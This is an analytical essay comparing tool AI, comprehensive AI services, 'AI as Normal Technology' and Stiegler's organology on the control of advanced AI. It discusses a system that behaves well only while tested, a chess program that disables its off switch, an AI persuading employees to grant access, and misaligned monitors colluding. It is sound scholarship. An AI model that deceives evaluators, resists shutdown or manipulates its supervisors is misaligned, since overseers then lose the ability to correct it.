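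A system can gain power because people grant it or because the system takes it. "AI as Normal Technology" is more convincing about power that people grant. It considers the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that takes over the world's resources because someone told it to make as many paperclips as possible, and questions how such a system would have come to control anything important. Organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot that stole from a shop because its owner wanted paperclips quickly would fail at a small task, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

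That answer does not cover a system that behaves well only because it is being tested. "AI as Normal Technology" accepts that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but treats it as an engineering problem. It argues that developers can test for deception, look inside the system and use other AI systems to catch it.

Instrumental convergence concerns power that a system takes. In the earlier chess example, the program left its off switch alone as long as its chance of disabling the switch was below 90 per cent. Control, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, means keeping such chances low from outside the system. In their reply they wrote that many limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so that a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is true of a missing password or a legal requirement, but less clearly true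 of a software barrier, which a more capable system may be better at breaking.

### Control without approving every action

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will act as agents. They call AI a tool in the sense that people control it, whereas Karnofsky's tool AI leaves every action to a person. They reject human approval of every action as a general method because it gives up most of the benefit of automation and people come to approve actions without looking. Both reasons also weigh against tool AI.

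"AI as Normal Technology" proposes defences that do not rely on a model's good intentions. Suppose someone asks a model to write a friendly email to a company's employee. The email may be marketing or the first step in a fraud, and the model usually lacks the information to tell which. Filters on incoming mail, secure browsers and staff training protect the employee in both cases. According to the paper, the same defences should also help against an AI system with bad aims of its own.

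Between these extremes they describe a range of methods, most of which engineers already use:

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Auditing | Inspectors check a system before release and at intervals afterwards |
| Monitoring | Operators watch a running system and step in when it behaves unexpectedly |
| Least privilege | A system gets only the access that its task requires |
| Circuit breakers | Operations stop automatically when a measure passes a set limit |
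| Reversible actions | People can undo what the system has done |
| Layered oversight | Simpler, more reliable AI systems watch over more capable ones |

An agent that books travel could be kept within limits without a person approving each booking. It might hold a card with a low limit, make only refundable reservations and stop after three failed payments. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that people will spend a growing share of their work specifying such tasks and supervising the systems that do them, much as factory workers went from handling materials to running machines.

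Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to do much to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. In self-driving cars, for example, Waymo had a reputation for caution and came to lead the market, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed. They give social media as a counterexample, because competition there made companies rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms despite complaints about harm. They explain the difference by how easily people can trace the harm, since everyone can see which car hit a pedestrian, whereas researchers still disagree about how news feeds affect their readers.

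By this reasoning, markets will do little to control an agent whose damage falls on strangers or stays hidden. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, which makes the work harder to follow, but it calls the added risk a natural check on that temptation. The risk is a check only if the company that takes it also pays for the damage, so the argument needs the liability rules and safety regulation that the paper also supports.

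### Why they call superintelligence incoherent

Control is easier if AI never becomes much more capable than its supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the usual idea of superintelligence, a mind as far above people as people are above mice, makes little sense. Stiegler shared two of their reasons. One is Kelly's objection to Bostrom, that intelligence has no single scale. The other is that human ability has never been only biological. People can now alter the planet's climate because their knowledge and tools have improved, while their bodies have hardly changed. AI is another such tool, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with people who use AI, not with people alone.

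The AI Futures Project answers with a parody paper that uses similar reasoning to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. Size, like intelligence, has no single definition, since a snake can be longer than a person and much thinner. But a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person, and a large enough gap in ability would be just as plain. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence is too vague to compare, but it doesn't address the comparison between AI and people who use AI.

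That comparison has a different weakness, because a person who can consult an AI can always do at least as well as the AI by copying its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this already happens in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Such a team matches the AI's performance but provides no check on it. For control, it matters whether people still contribute something the AI would have missed.

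"AI as Normal Technology" treats chess as an exception because it rewards fast calculation, and argues that speed matters little in most real work. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. The paper also argues that in many other fields, trained people are already close to the best possible performance.

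To make this concrete, they predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predicted that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They were unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasters and limited patience in persuaders.

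### Testing the prediction about forecasting

Organizers of forecasting contests often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Some error is unavoidable. If an event has an 80 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster says 80 per cent and still scores 0.16 on average. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best human forecasters are near the minimum possible error. Nobody can observe that minimum directly, so their claim is hard to check except by seeing whether anyone does better.

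For a time the evidence favoured them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems in four successive quarters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the professionals led in all four, by the widest margin in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus (2026) said in February that AI models were still behind the professionals, but projected that AI would overtake them by the middle of 2027.

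The gap then narrowed quickly. Most of the leading systems are ordinary language models inside a program that guides them through research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that launched three subagents and read 16 websites within two minutes, then put the chance of halving respiratory infections in the United States by 2040 at 7 per cent. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on ForecastBench, its continuing test of AI forecasts, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It found the results more consistent with AI matching superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) than with AI surpassing them.

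An AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The win casts serious doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but does not refute it, because the Cup ranks separate entrants and they had teams particularly in mind. The Cup's questions also went beyond geopolitics. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* lists one about the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and another about the price of Brent crude oil.

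A forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI's recent tournament successes are more like "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests, and that the top human forecasters already use AI for research. Narayanan and Kapoor generally favour comparing AI with people who use AI, but in their prediction the people have only simple tools.

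Some AI systems may also score well by copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the results, complained in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 entrants as of 11 August 2026 and found none that reliably beat the market price. The superforecasters' median did not reliably beat it either, so neither group clearly adds information beyond the market price.

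Parity with human experts is compatible with the prediction, because if they are close to the irreducible error, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. If AI systems go on to beat teams of professionals by a growing margin on geopolitical questions, both the prediction and the reasoning behind it fail. People may still be ahead on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a market crash, which are the forecasts policymakers need most. Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

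### Testing the prediction about persuasion

Persuasion matters more directly to control. An AI system without a password can get one by persuading someone to share it, and circuit breakers don't protect against a supervisor the system has won over. Narayanan and Kapoor said that control would be much more tractable if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the most demanding test so far of AI against human persuaders, with 6,923 people in nearly 19,000 written conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human.

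The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

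The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The unrestricted AI also made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. Across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more, whether or not the claims were true.

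In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, neither effect on donations was detectable. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had disappeared.

None of this tests the literal prediction, which is about people acting against their own interests. People give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier experiment in which participants gave up £20 to charity, because people often donate willingly, and that objection is stronger for £1. The condition about acting against one's interests was already in their 2025 essay, so they did not add it after seeing the results. The participants were also paid volunteers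 talking to strangers, whereas a bank official guarding a password has training and rules to rely on.

The study does undermine the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained persuaders had been near the limit of persuasion, AI should not have beaten champions by several points. Its advantage came from speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor had thought irrelevant in most fields. Speed also seems to explain much of AI's progress in forecasting, where an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take the Preseen forecaster a week. Narayanan and Kapoor could count slow typing among the minor human weaknesses they allowed for, but the supervisor of a real AI system will have to oversee it working at full speed.

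The condition about self-interest also gives less protection than it seems to, because people who act against their interests have often come to believe they are serving them. The participants could barely tell who was misleading them, since the share of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied. An AI seeking access could therefore give an employee enough plausible claims to make granting it look like the responsible choice, without having to persuade them to harm the company. No experiment has tested this with real stakes.

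### Control against a more capable opponent

The members of the AI Futures Project agree that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, but they doubt that it will last beyond that stage. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides computer security into cases where the attacker is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and cases where it isn't. A good password stops ordinary criminals but not Mossad. Spy agencies that face such opponents also vet the loyalty of their own staff, and the critics see alignment as the equivalent of that vetting.

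Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders will also have powerful AI and can inspect the internals of the system they are guarding against. The critics reply that this fails if the defenders' AI systems are also misaligned, because the two sides' systems could collude. Drexler's conditions for hindering collusion partly answer this, but someone has to arrange for many different systems with opposed objectives. In their September reply, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthroughs, though they asserted this more than they argued for it. They returned to loss of control in a further essay in September 2026.

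In their reply, the authors chose not to answer the critics point by point. They thought that Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the critique, had judged statements from their worldview by the assumptions of another. On forecasting, for example, he had asked why evolution would have brought people exactly to the limit of what is possible. They had never claimed that it did, because in their view human ability includes the use of tools and rises as tools improve. They have a point, but his broader question stands, because earlier observers could have declared pundits, and later individual superforecasters, the limit of human skill, and would have been wrong each time.

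The two groups also disagree about how to treat uncertain dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the question. The critics object that nuclear war, which the essay treats as a different kind of risk, also has no agreed probability. They add that in early 2020 some people dismissed the new coronavirus because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. The asteroid arguably supports both sides, since astronomers were right to keep measuring, but an early start on preparations would have been very useful if they had confirmed a collision.

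The critics also argue for early action on dangers that may be decades away, comparing AI with climate change and antibiotic resistance, where acting earlier would have been cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor favour a more general kind of preparation, which they call resilience, to help society absorb shocks that nobody foresaw. Both groups support transparency rules for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of incidents, and the critics describe Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75 per cent allies.

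The proposals differ on who should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to restrict it to a few companies or states, because a flaw in one widely used model would then affect everyone and a few organizations would hold too much power. They favour releasing models openly so that defenders everywhere can use them. They acknowledge that if they are wrong about what AI will become, open release could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and nobody can recall an open model after its release.

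## Where the four views agree and where they part

Narayanan and Kapoor address their advice mainly to policymakers. Karnofsky addressed programmers, Drexler addressed the people who design AI systems, and Stiegler addressed whole societies. They chose different audiences partly because they studied different things.

Direct comparisons of the views are scarce. Kwapińska compares general organology with Schelling's philosophy of nature, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* examines tool AI and close relatives such as the oracle. The table below and the parallels after it are therefore interpretations of the original writings, except where the text names someone who drew a parallel.

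| | What the authors study | Where they locate agency | What they fear most | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | A program and the person who reads its output | In the user, who follows the advice or doesn't | An agent that acts on a flawed goal before anyone can test it | Programmers, then the user at each decision |
| Comprehensive AI services | Tasks and the services that perform them | In the clients who set tasks, and within limits in some services | Open-ended agents, and people who misuse services | Developers who keep roles separate, and leaders who keep strategic decisions |
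| AI as normal technology | A technology as firms and governments take it up | In people and organizations | People and firms using AI for their own ends | Policymakers, regulators and the organizations that use AI |
| General organology | Body and mind, artefacts and institutions together | In the relations among them, which platform companies now dominate | The loss of knowledge and of diversity | Public institutions, researchers and local communities, more than markets |

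The entry on agency in general organology is the least certain, because Stiegler wrote little on the question and Kwapińska had to reconstruct his answer.

Studying a larger unit reveals more harms but leads to less definite advice. For example, a programmer can follow Karnofsky's advice by changing one line of code, but following Stiegler's would require people to act together.

### Agreements in substance

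Narayanan and Kapoor explain human power much as Stiegler did with exosomatization, the making of organs outside the body. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls modern humans "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology, though their bodies differ little. Both accounts undermine the idea of AI as a rival species, because people have always become more powerful by adding technology to themselves.

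The views differ on what happens to the person who uses the tool. Suppose a translator scores 60 on a test unaided and 90 with an AI system, and after five years of using the system scores only 40 unaided. Narayanan and Kapoor measure what people can do with AI, so they would record a gain of 30 points. Stiegler would also count the 20-point loss in unaided skill. That loss also matters for control, since the translator needs unaided skill to notice when the system is wrong.

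Drexler and Stiegler agree that people have mistaken AI for a living thing. Drexler complained that technical studies avoid openly biological assumptions but make hidden ones. These studies tend to assume that an advanced AI system will exist continuously as an individual, learn from its own experience, develop by modifying itself and pursue goals in the wider world. An animal needs all of these traits to survive and reproduce. Engineers can instead build a system that starts on demand, performs a task and stops, and improve it by replacing it with a new version.

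This fits Stiegler's view that AI is an organ, not an organism. A kidney does not look for food or defend itself, because the body does both for it. A technical organ likewise depends on people to build, run and repair it. On either account, expecting AI to protect its own existence by nature means attributing the needs of a whole organism to one of its parts.

However, Drexler described continuity, self-modification and goals in the wider world as optional for engineered systems, so engineers can also include them. He also contrasted engineering with evolution, whereas Stiegler held that technology is not the opposite of life "but its evolution". Drexler can more easily explain why an AI system would lack a survival instinct, since nobody had to select it for survival. But if Stiegler is right that evolution continues in artefacts, selection continues too, and we would expect the tropisms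 that Drexler conceded, such as the tendency of surviving software to be the kind that avoids being discarded.

Drexler also divides decisions between people and machines in nearly the same way as Narayanan and Kapoor. He expected that competition would lead people to leave fast decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, to AI. He thought people would keep strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and leave more time to think. A system able to make an excellent decision could instead offer several excellent options, so leaders would lose little by choosing for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work similarly in their nuclear reactor example. At the strategic level, this arrangement amounts to Karnofsky's tool AI, with agents doing the lower-level work.

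Stiegler's concerns apply even there. Drexler allowed that a leader under time pressure could look through the options and "make a quick, gut choice". The quality of that choice depends on the leader's experience, and someone who has spent years picking from a machine's lists may have little experience of working out a strategy.

### The same words with different meanings

Karnofsky assumes that the user of a tool is complete without it. The user knows where to go and can judge a route, and the program supplies information. Drexler makes a related assumption when he writes that AI services are "neutral in their potential applications", since people can use the same service to help or to harm.

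Stiegler denied that such a user exists. In his account, bodily organs never work apart from artificial ones, and in the Nanjing lectures he added that the arrangement between them can become toxic for the body. An essay on his ideas published by Biennale Warszawa, a Polish cultural institution, describes computing machines that "now make us to a far greater extent than we make them" and calls them "no longer mere tools".

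This objection does not refute Drexler's point that clients supply a service's purpose, which is part of what he meant by neutrality. He also listed services that please the people they harm among the dangers. Stiegler's *pharmakon* has no fixed purpose either, since every technique can be poison or remedy. The dispute is about the client, because if using a service changes what clients want and how well they can judge it, their approval is weaker evidence that the service is good for them.

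A technology can change its users a little or a lot, so "tool" and "organ" need not be exclusive categories. *More than a tool* (Vacura, 2025) classifies technologies by how much, and in what way, they come between people and the world, and distinguishes five stages in their history. On such a scale, a spade and a chatbot can both be tools while affecting their users to very different degrees.

The views also differ in how they use the word "control". In the three English-language views, people control AI, whereas Stiegler wrote more often about technologies that control people. He used the term "hyper-control" for digital systems that steer behaviour and replace older social systems. Narayanan and Kapoor take the modern factory worker as a model for the growing work of controlling AI, and note that the reorganization of electrified factories gave workers more autonomy. Stiegler, by contrast,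 used the nineteenth-century factory as his first example of proletarianization, the loss of knowledge to machines.

Both descriptions can be accurate. A line supervisor may understand machinery that no craftsman had to deal with and still be unable to make the product by hand. The safety question is whether the new knowledge is enough to catch the machine's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires that it is, but they also give a reason to doubt this when they warn that people who must approve every action become a rubber stamp.

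The authors also disagree about speed, though less than it first appears. Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic effects to take decades, but their argument does not depend on slow research, so they could accept much of Drexler's forecast of ever faster progress in AI methods. They would be more doubtful that AI services can also speed up the slow work of turning methods into reliable products.

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example, as Drexler does, but draw the opposite lesson. Drexler described cars that pool their experience, so that a thousand of them gather in one day what a single car would need almost three years to gather. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that safety limits how much larger each round of testing can be than the last. Drexler's calculation is correct for a given fleet, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the fleet grows slowly. Their explanation applies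 less to software that developers can test in simulation, where a failed attempt does almost no harm.

Stiegler cared about speed for another reason. He objected to technical change that runs ahead of the knowledge and institutions needed to live with it, and to automatic decisions that leave no time for deliberation. Part of his interview with Radio Web MACBA, the online radio of Barcelona's museum of contemporary art, is titled "A pharmacological critique of acceleration". By "pharmacological" he meant that the critique looks for the remedy as well as the poison. By his standard, a change that takes decades can still be too fast. The 40 years that factories needed to profit from electricity look slow to an economist but are roughly one working life. The web opened to the public around 1993, and 25 years later he thought that schools, families and governments had still not caught up with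 it.

In a lecture on AI, Stiegler called it "an ordinary reality of everyday life", which is close to "normal technology", and asked what its function should be. Adrian Mróz, who builds on his work, likewise writes that AI should be examined as a *pharmakon*, "as is the case with every technology". For Narayanan and Kapoor, calling AI normal implies that familiar institutions such as regulators, courts and safety standards can cope with it, but Stiegler thought digital technology was destroying such institutions.

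They also differ about how much is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and other results of what they call "the current path of capitalism". They consider these dangers extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Stiegler blamed many of the same economic forces, but he placed AI at the end of the Anthropocene, the era in which human industry transforms the Earth. He expected that era to end in the destruction of life unless societies changed course.

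### A navigation app that everyone uses

Karnofsky's model of a safe tool was Google Maps. Suppose every driver in a town uses an app that recommends whichever route is fastest for that driver at that moment. The effect on traffic can be worked out using Braess's paradox, named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that a new road can make everyone's journey longer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions the paradox in connection with navigation apps. The numbers below come from the usual textbook version, and the application to the four views is an interpretation.

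Every morning, 4,000 drivers cross the town. The northern route starts on a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it, and ends on a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers divide evenly between the routes, because if one were slower some of them would switch. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 cars, so every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

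Now a link that takes no time to cross opens between the midpoints of the two routes. A driver can use it to take both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, while a wide road takes 45. Each driver therefore does best to take the narrow roads, whatever the others do. Once everyone does so, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the wide roads would need 85 minutes, so nobody goes back. Each driver's journey is now 15 minutes longer than before the link opened, which adds up to 1,000 hours every morning.

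With a navigation app, nobody has to build the link. It could be a side street that only its residents used until the app began to recommend it. The results then depend on how many drivers follow the app, if the rest continue to divide evenly between the old routes:

| Drivers on the shortcut | Their journey (minutes) | Other drivers' journey (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
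| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

With 500 users, the app looks like a success. Each saves 20 minutes, and the town's average travel time falls slightly. Beyond that number, every additional user raises the average, although the shortcut is still faster for that user than the alternatives. Once 2,500 drivers use it, the shortcut takes 65 minutes, so its users have gained nothing and everyone else is worse off. No person or part of the system was trying to cause this.

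Real traffic is much messier than this model. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reports that people regularly blame GPS devices, Google Maps and Waze for such effects, especially in Los Angeles. These accusations are not measurements, so the example shows only that the effect is possible.

The app passes Karnofsky's tests for a tool, and its advice is correct, since the shortcut is each driver's fastest route. A driver who refuses the advice only arrives later. The tests miss a problem described in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. People ask for directions in order to follow them, so with enough users "drivers become appendages of the 'Tool' AI". Being able to refuse protects a driver from bad advice, but it doesn't prevent this harm, which comes from giving good advice to everyone.

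In Drexler's terms, the app is a well-bounded service that handles one trip with a few seconds of computing and then stops. The 80-minute journey illustrates his point that rational agents can leave one another worse off. He expected "unintended, perverse interactions" among services to be routine and thought researchers would learn from them. Developers could respond with another service that forecasts the town's traffic and assigns routes.

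That service would need more power than an adviser has. The lowest possible average, 64.7 minutes, requires 500 drivers to take the shortcut while 3,500 stay on the slower routes. Somebody has to choose the 500, perhaps by rotation. The service must then hide the shortcut from everyone else or keep them off it, because any of them would save time by using it. It would reduce traffic by giving some clients worse advice than it could. Its developers would have to decide whether to put the individual driver or the town first.

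Narayanan and Kapoor's approach offers a simpler remedy. The town could close the side street to through traffic, which would bring back the 65-minute journey without any change to the app. Closing the street is cheap and reversible, and officials can order it without understanding the software. This is a strong argument for putting limits outside the system.

It works only if somebody notices the problem. A trial with 500 drivers would have shown a benefit, so an audit before release could have approved the app. After release, drivers cannot see the shorter journey they would have had without it, and they may blame the delay on the growth of the town. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this difficulty with social media, where people struggle to trace harm to its cause. Gradual adoption helps because it gives officials time to compare journeys as the number of users grows. Spreading AI among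 many providers, which Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, does not help. Ten rival apps that each recommend the fastest route would produce the same 80 minutes, and an app that left out the shortcut would lose customers to one that included it.

Stiegler was concerned about a different harm, the loss of knowledge, which closing the street would not repair. His *Anamnesis and Hypomnesis*, published by Ars Industrialis, attributes this loss to people entrusting more and more of their memory to devices, including GPS guidance. A philosophical article, *Dis-placed travel*, describes the change more precisely. Map readers have to work out their position and direction and keep track of both as they move, while drivers who follow GPS do not. These arguments, based on what the task requires, make a loss of skill plausible but do not measure it, and many drivers were never good at reading maps.

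*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a diagnosis similar to Stiegler's but reaches the opposite conclusion. Its example is drivers who follow GPS directions, become "deskilled" and end up causing more errors than they correct. It infers that at some point there is little reason to keep a person involved. Stiegler inferred that people should redesign the device and the institutions around it so that users gain knowledge from it. A navigation app redesigned this way might show drivers the traffic across the whole town, and residents could use the same information to decide together which streets should carry it. This would probably be slower and less convenient than following an arrow. Which conclusion is better depends on whether the driver's knowledge has any value beyond getting them to work sooner.

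Drivers' own knowledge of the town has some value on Karnofsky's view and on Narayanan and Kapoor's, even if neither treats its loss as a harm in itself. A driver who learned the town before the app existed can compare the app's advice with what she knows, so for her it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Someone who has never driven without the app has much less to compare it with. The drivers are also largely the same people as the residents who would have to notice that the morning journey had become longer, suspect that the side street was the cause and ask the council to close it.

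## What each view predicts, prescribes or settles by definition

Suppose a resident of that town asks whether the navigation app could one day act on its own and refuse correction. One answer is a forecast that it won't. Another is a claim about what is possible, that the app doesn't need this ability to give equally good directions. A third is a prescription that nobody should build an app that could do this. A fourth is a definition, that an app is always part of a town of drivers, streets and officials, so "on its own" is the wrong description. All four sound like reasons not to fear an independent optimizer, but evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

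### Four opinions about a waterworks

A city plans to buy an AI system for its reservoirs and pumps. One product only recommends water levels. Another, an independent optimizer, would set the levels it calculated to be best without the engineers' approval, and would work around them if they tried to change its settings. Four people at city hall disagree about what will happen.

The treasurer predicts that the city will never have the independent system, because it can't afford one. She regrets this because she believes nothing else could get the city through a long drought.

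The chief engineer thinks the advisory product would handle a drought just as well. He still expects the council to buy the independent one, because the supplier is offering a discount. He doesn't object, because he trusts its judgement.

The mayor opposes the independent system because nobody could correct its mistakes. She also believes it would save more water than any alternative, and that the council will outvote her.

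The city's historian regards the waterworks as a single arrangement of pipes, software, staff and customers, and thinks no part of it should be called independent. He expects the council to install software that overrides its engineers, agrees that nothing else would work as well, and welcomes it. The other three would all call that software independent.

Each of them accepts one claim and rejects the other three without contradiction, so no claim entails another. The historian's definition changes what people call the software, but the engineers still can't change its settings.

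The claims can still support one another. If advisory software works as well as the alternative, the mayor can recommend it without asking the council to accept worse performance. If the council then follows her advice, the treasurer's forecast comes true, but for a reason unrelated to money.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) similarly sorts the premises of well-known arguments about AI risk into factual, definitional and evaluative ones, and notes which of them the speaker leaves unstated. The forecast and the claim about possibility are both factual, but they need different evidence. A working prototype can show that something is possible, while a forecast also depends on what people will choose to build.

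### Tool AI as a default and as a safer choice

Karnofsky made several of these claims within a few lines of his 2012 essay, in a part reposted for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He said that a tool version of AGI was possible and that it should be "our default picture" of how AGI will work. He also called it "far more safe" than an agent, which is a reason to prefer it but not to expect it.

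His forecast was about how AGI would work, and his reply about the race for power showed that it left room for people to build agents anyway. He also claimed only that a tool could be "extraordinarily useful", which is consistent with it doing worse than an agent at every task.

Different observations would count against each part of the tool AI view. Tool AI would not be the default if developers released their most capable systems mainly to act. It would be impossible at that level of capability if the best systems could find good plans only by trying them in the world. The case for preferring tools would weaken if advice on a screen did as much harm as direct action, for instance because users carried it out without reading it.

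If people did not follow the advice, that would not show it was bad. One commenter on the reposted text compared Karnofsky to someone who, before the atomic bomb, expected scientists to agree not to build it. Another replied that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, a design meant to spread long-lasting radiation. The first commenter had a point about forecasting, since people do build dangerous things, but the existence of the atomic bomb does not show that building it was wise.

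Karnofsky also relied on a definition. He called it a "category error" to say that a tool wants something, because neither of its two steps is an instruction to maximize anything. No observation could count against this, because if a program misled its users to reach some goal, he could reply that it had never been a tool. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee that a product sold as a tool is one.

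Karnofsky had noticed the same problem in the opposing view. Omohundro's 2008 paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Karnofsky objected that this definition assumed what he was disputing.

### Drexler's "fortunate" match

Drexler separated description from prescription more openly than Karnofsky did, and devoted a chapter to the subject. He argued that developers already build AI as services, that this approach can reach very high levels of capability, and that it is comparatively safe. He therefore advised them to continue it deliberately. He called the match between description and advice "fortunate", because developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits the direction their work is already taking.

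The word "fortunate" implies that the match could fail. If a set of bounded services does a job for 100 dollars and a general agent does it for 120, following Drexler's advice saves a company 20 dollars a job. If the agent's price then falls to 60 dollars, following the same advice costs the company 40 dollars a job. The agent is no less dangerous than before, so the reason for the advice still holds, but companies now need a law or a shared agreement to make them follow it. Drexler was in roughly this position after his 2023 review, in which he expected general agents but still advised against them.

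Drexler's main claim is about what is possible. He wrote that general agents seem harder to build than services, riskier and no more valuable in use. Evidence could contradict any of these comparisons. The most damaging evidence would be an agent with open-ended goals that did a wide range of work better or more cheaply than any arrangement of bounded services with the same computing power. The goals would have to be open-ended because Drexler's model counts an agent with a limited assignment as a service.

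Drexler made a related argument about the range of AI systems that people could build. He accepted that others had argued persuasively that mind-like, rational superintelligence is an attractor, a state towards which systems tend to move. But he argued that its basin, the set of starting points from which systems would move towards it, covers far less than the whole range of highly capable systems. If so, people can build capable systems that will not become mind-like. However, if the most profitable systems lie inside the basin, most developers will start there, however small it is.

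Drexler's clearest forecast about control is that people will keep strategic decisions for themselves. If companies with strategies set by an AI system regularly did better than those whose leaders chose among AI's proposals, the forecast would fail, and the pressure to hand over such decisions would grow.

Drexler states in a heading that the services approach mitigates but does not solve the problem of controlling general agents, so he doesn't rely on the word "service" to show that AI is safe.

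### What "normal" commits its authors to

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute introduces "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription. They also call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", which means that control is possible and advisable, but not that people will keep it. They offered their separate prediction as the median outcome and did not attach probabilities to it.

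Narayanan and Kapoor later said in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the view was "as much a prescription as a prediction". They reasoned that human choices could still lead to very different futures, including one like the *AI 2027* scenario. Their forecast therefore depends partly on whether people take their advice. If a company ignored that advice and lost control of a system, they could still say the advice was sound. But they also predict that market forces, with help from regulation, will lead most organizations to keep people in control. Widespread neglect of controls would count against that prediction, even if the controls would have worked.

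They also reported that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and called it a very weak claim. Its core is that a long chain of causes runs from AI capability to social effects, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Hardly anyone would deny this, since a technology must be used before it can change much. But it doesn't support the stronger, less obvious claim that these interventions will be enough to control a very capable system.

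Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so it seems to count against this claim, as it does against Drexler's view of basic research. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent access to other people's computers already amounts to deployment. But if any system that could do harm counts as deployed, their claim becomes true by definition.

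*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, gives a more definite test. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with three opponents who had co-written *AI 2027*, to set out what they agreed on. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if anyone developed and deployed such a system within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Their view might still hold if strong AGI took longer to arrive.

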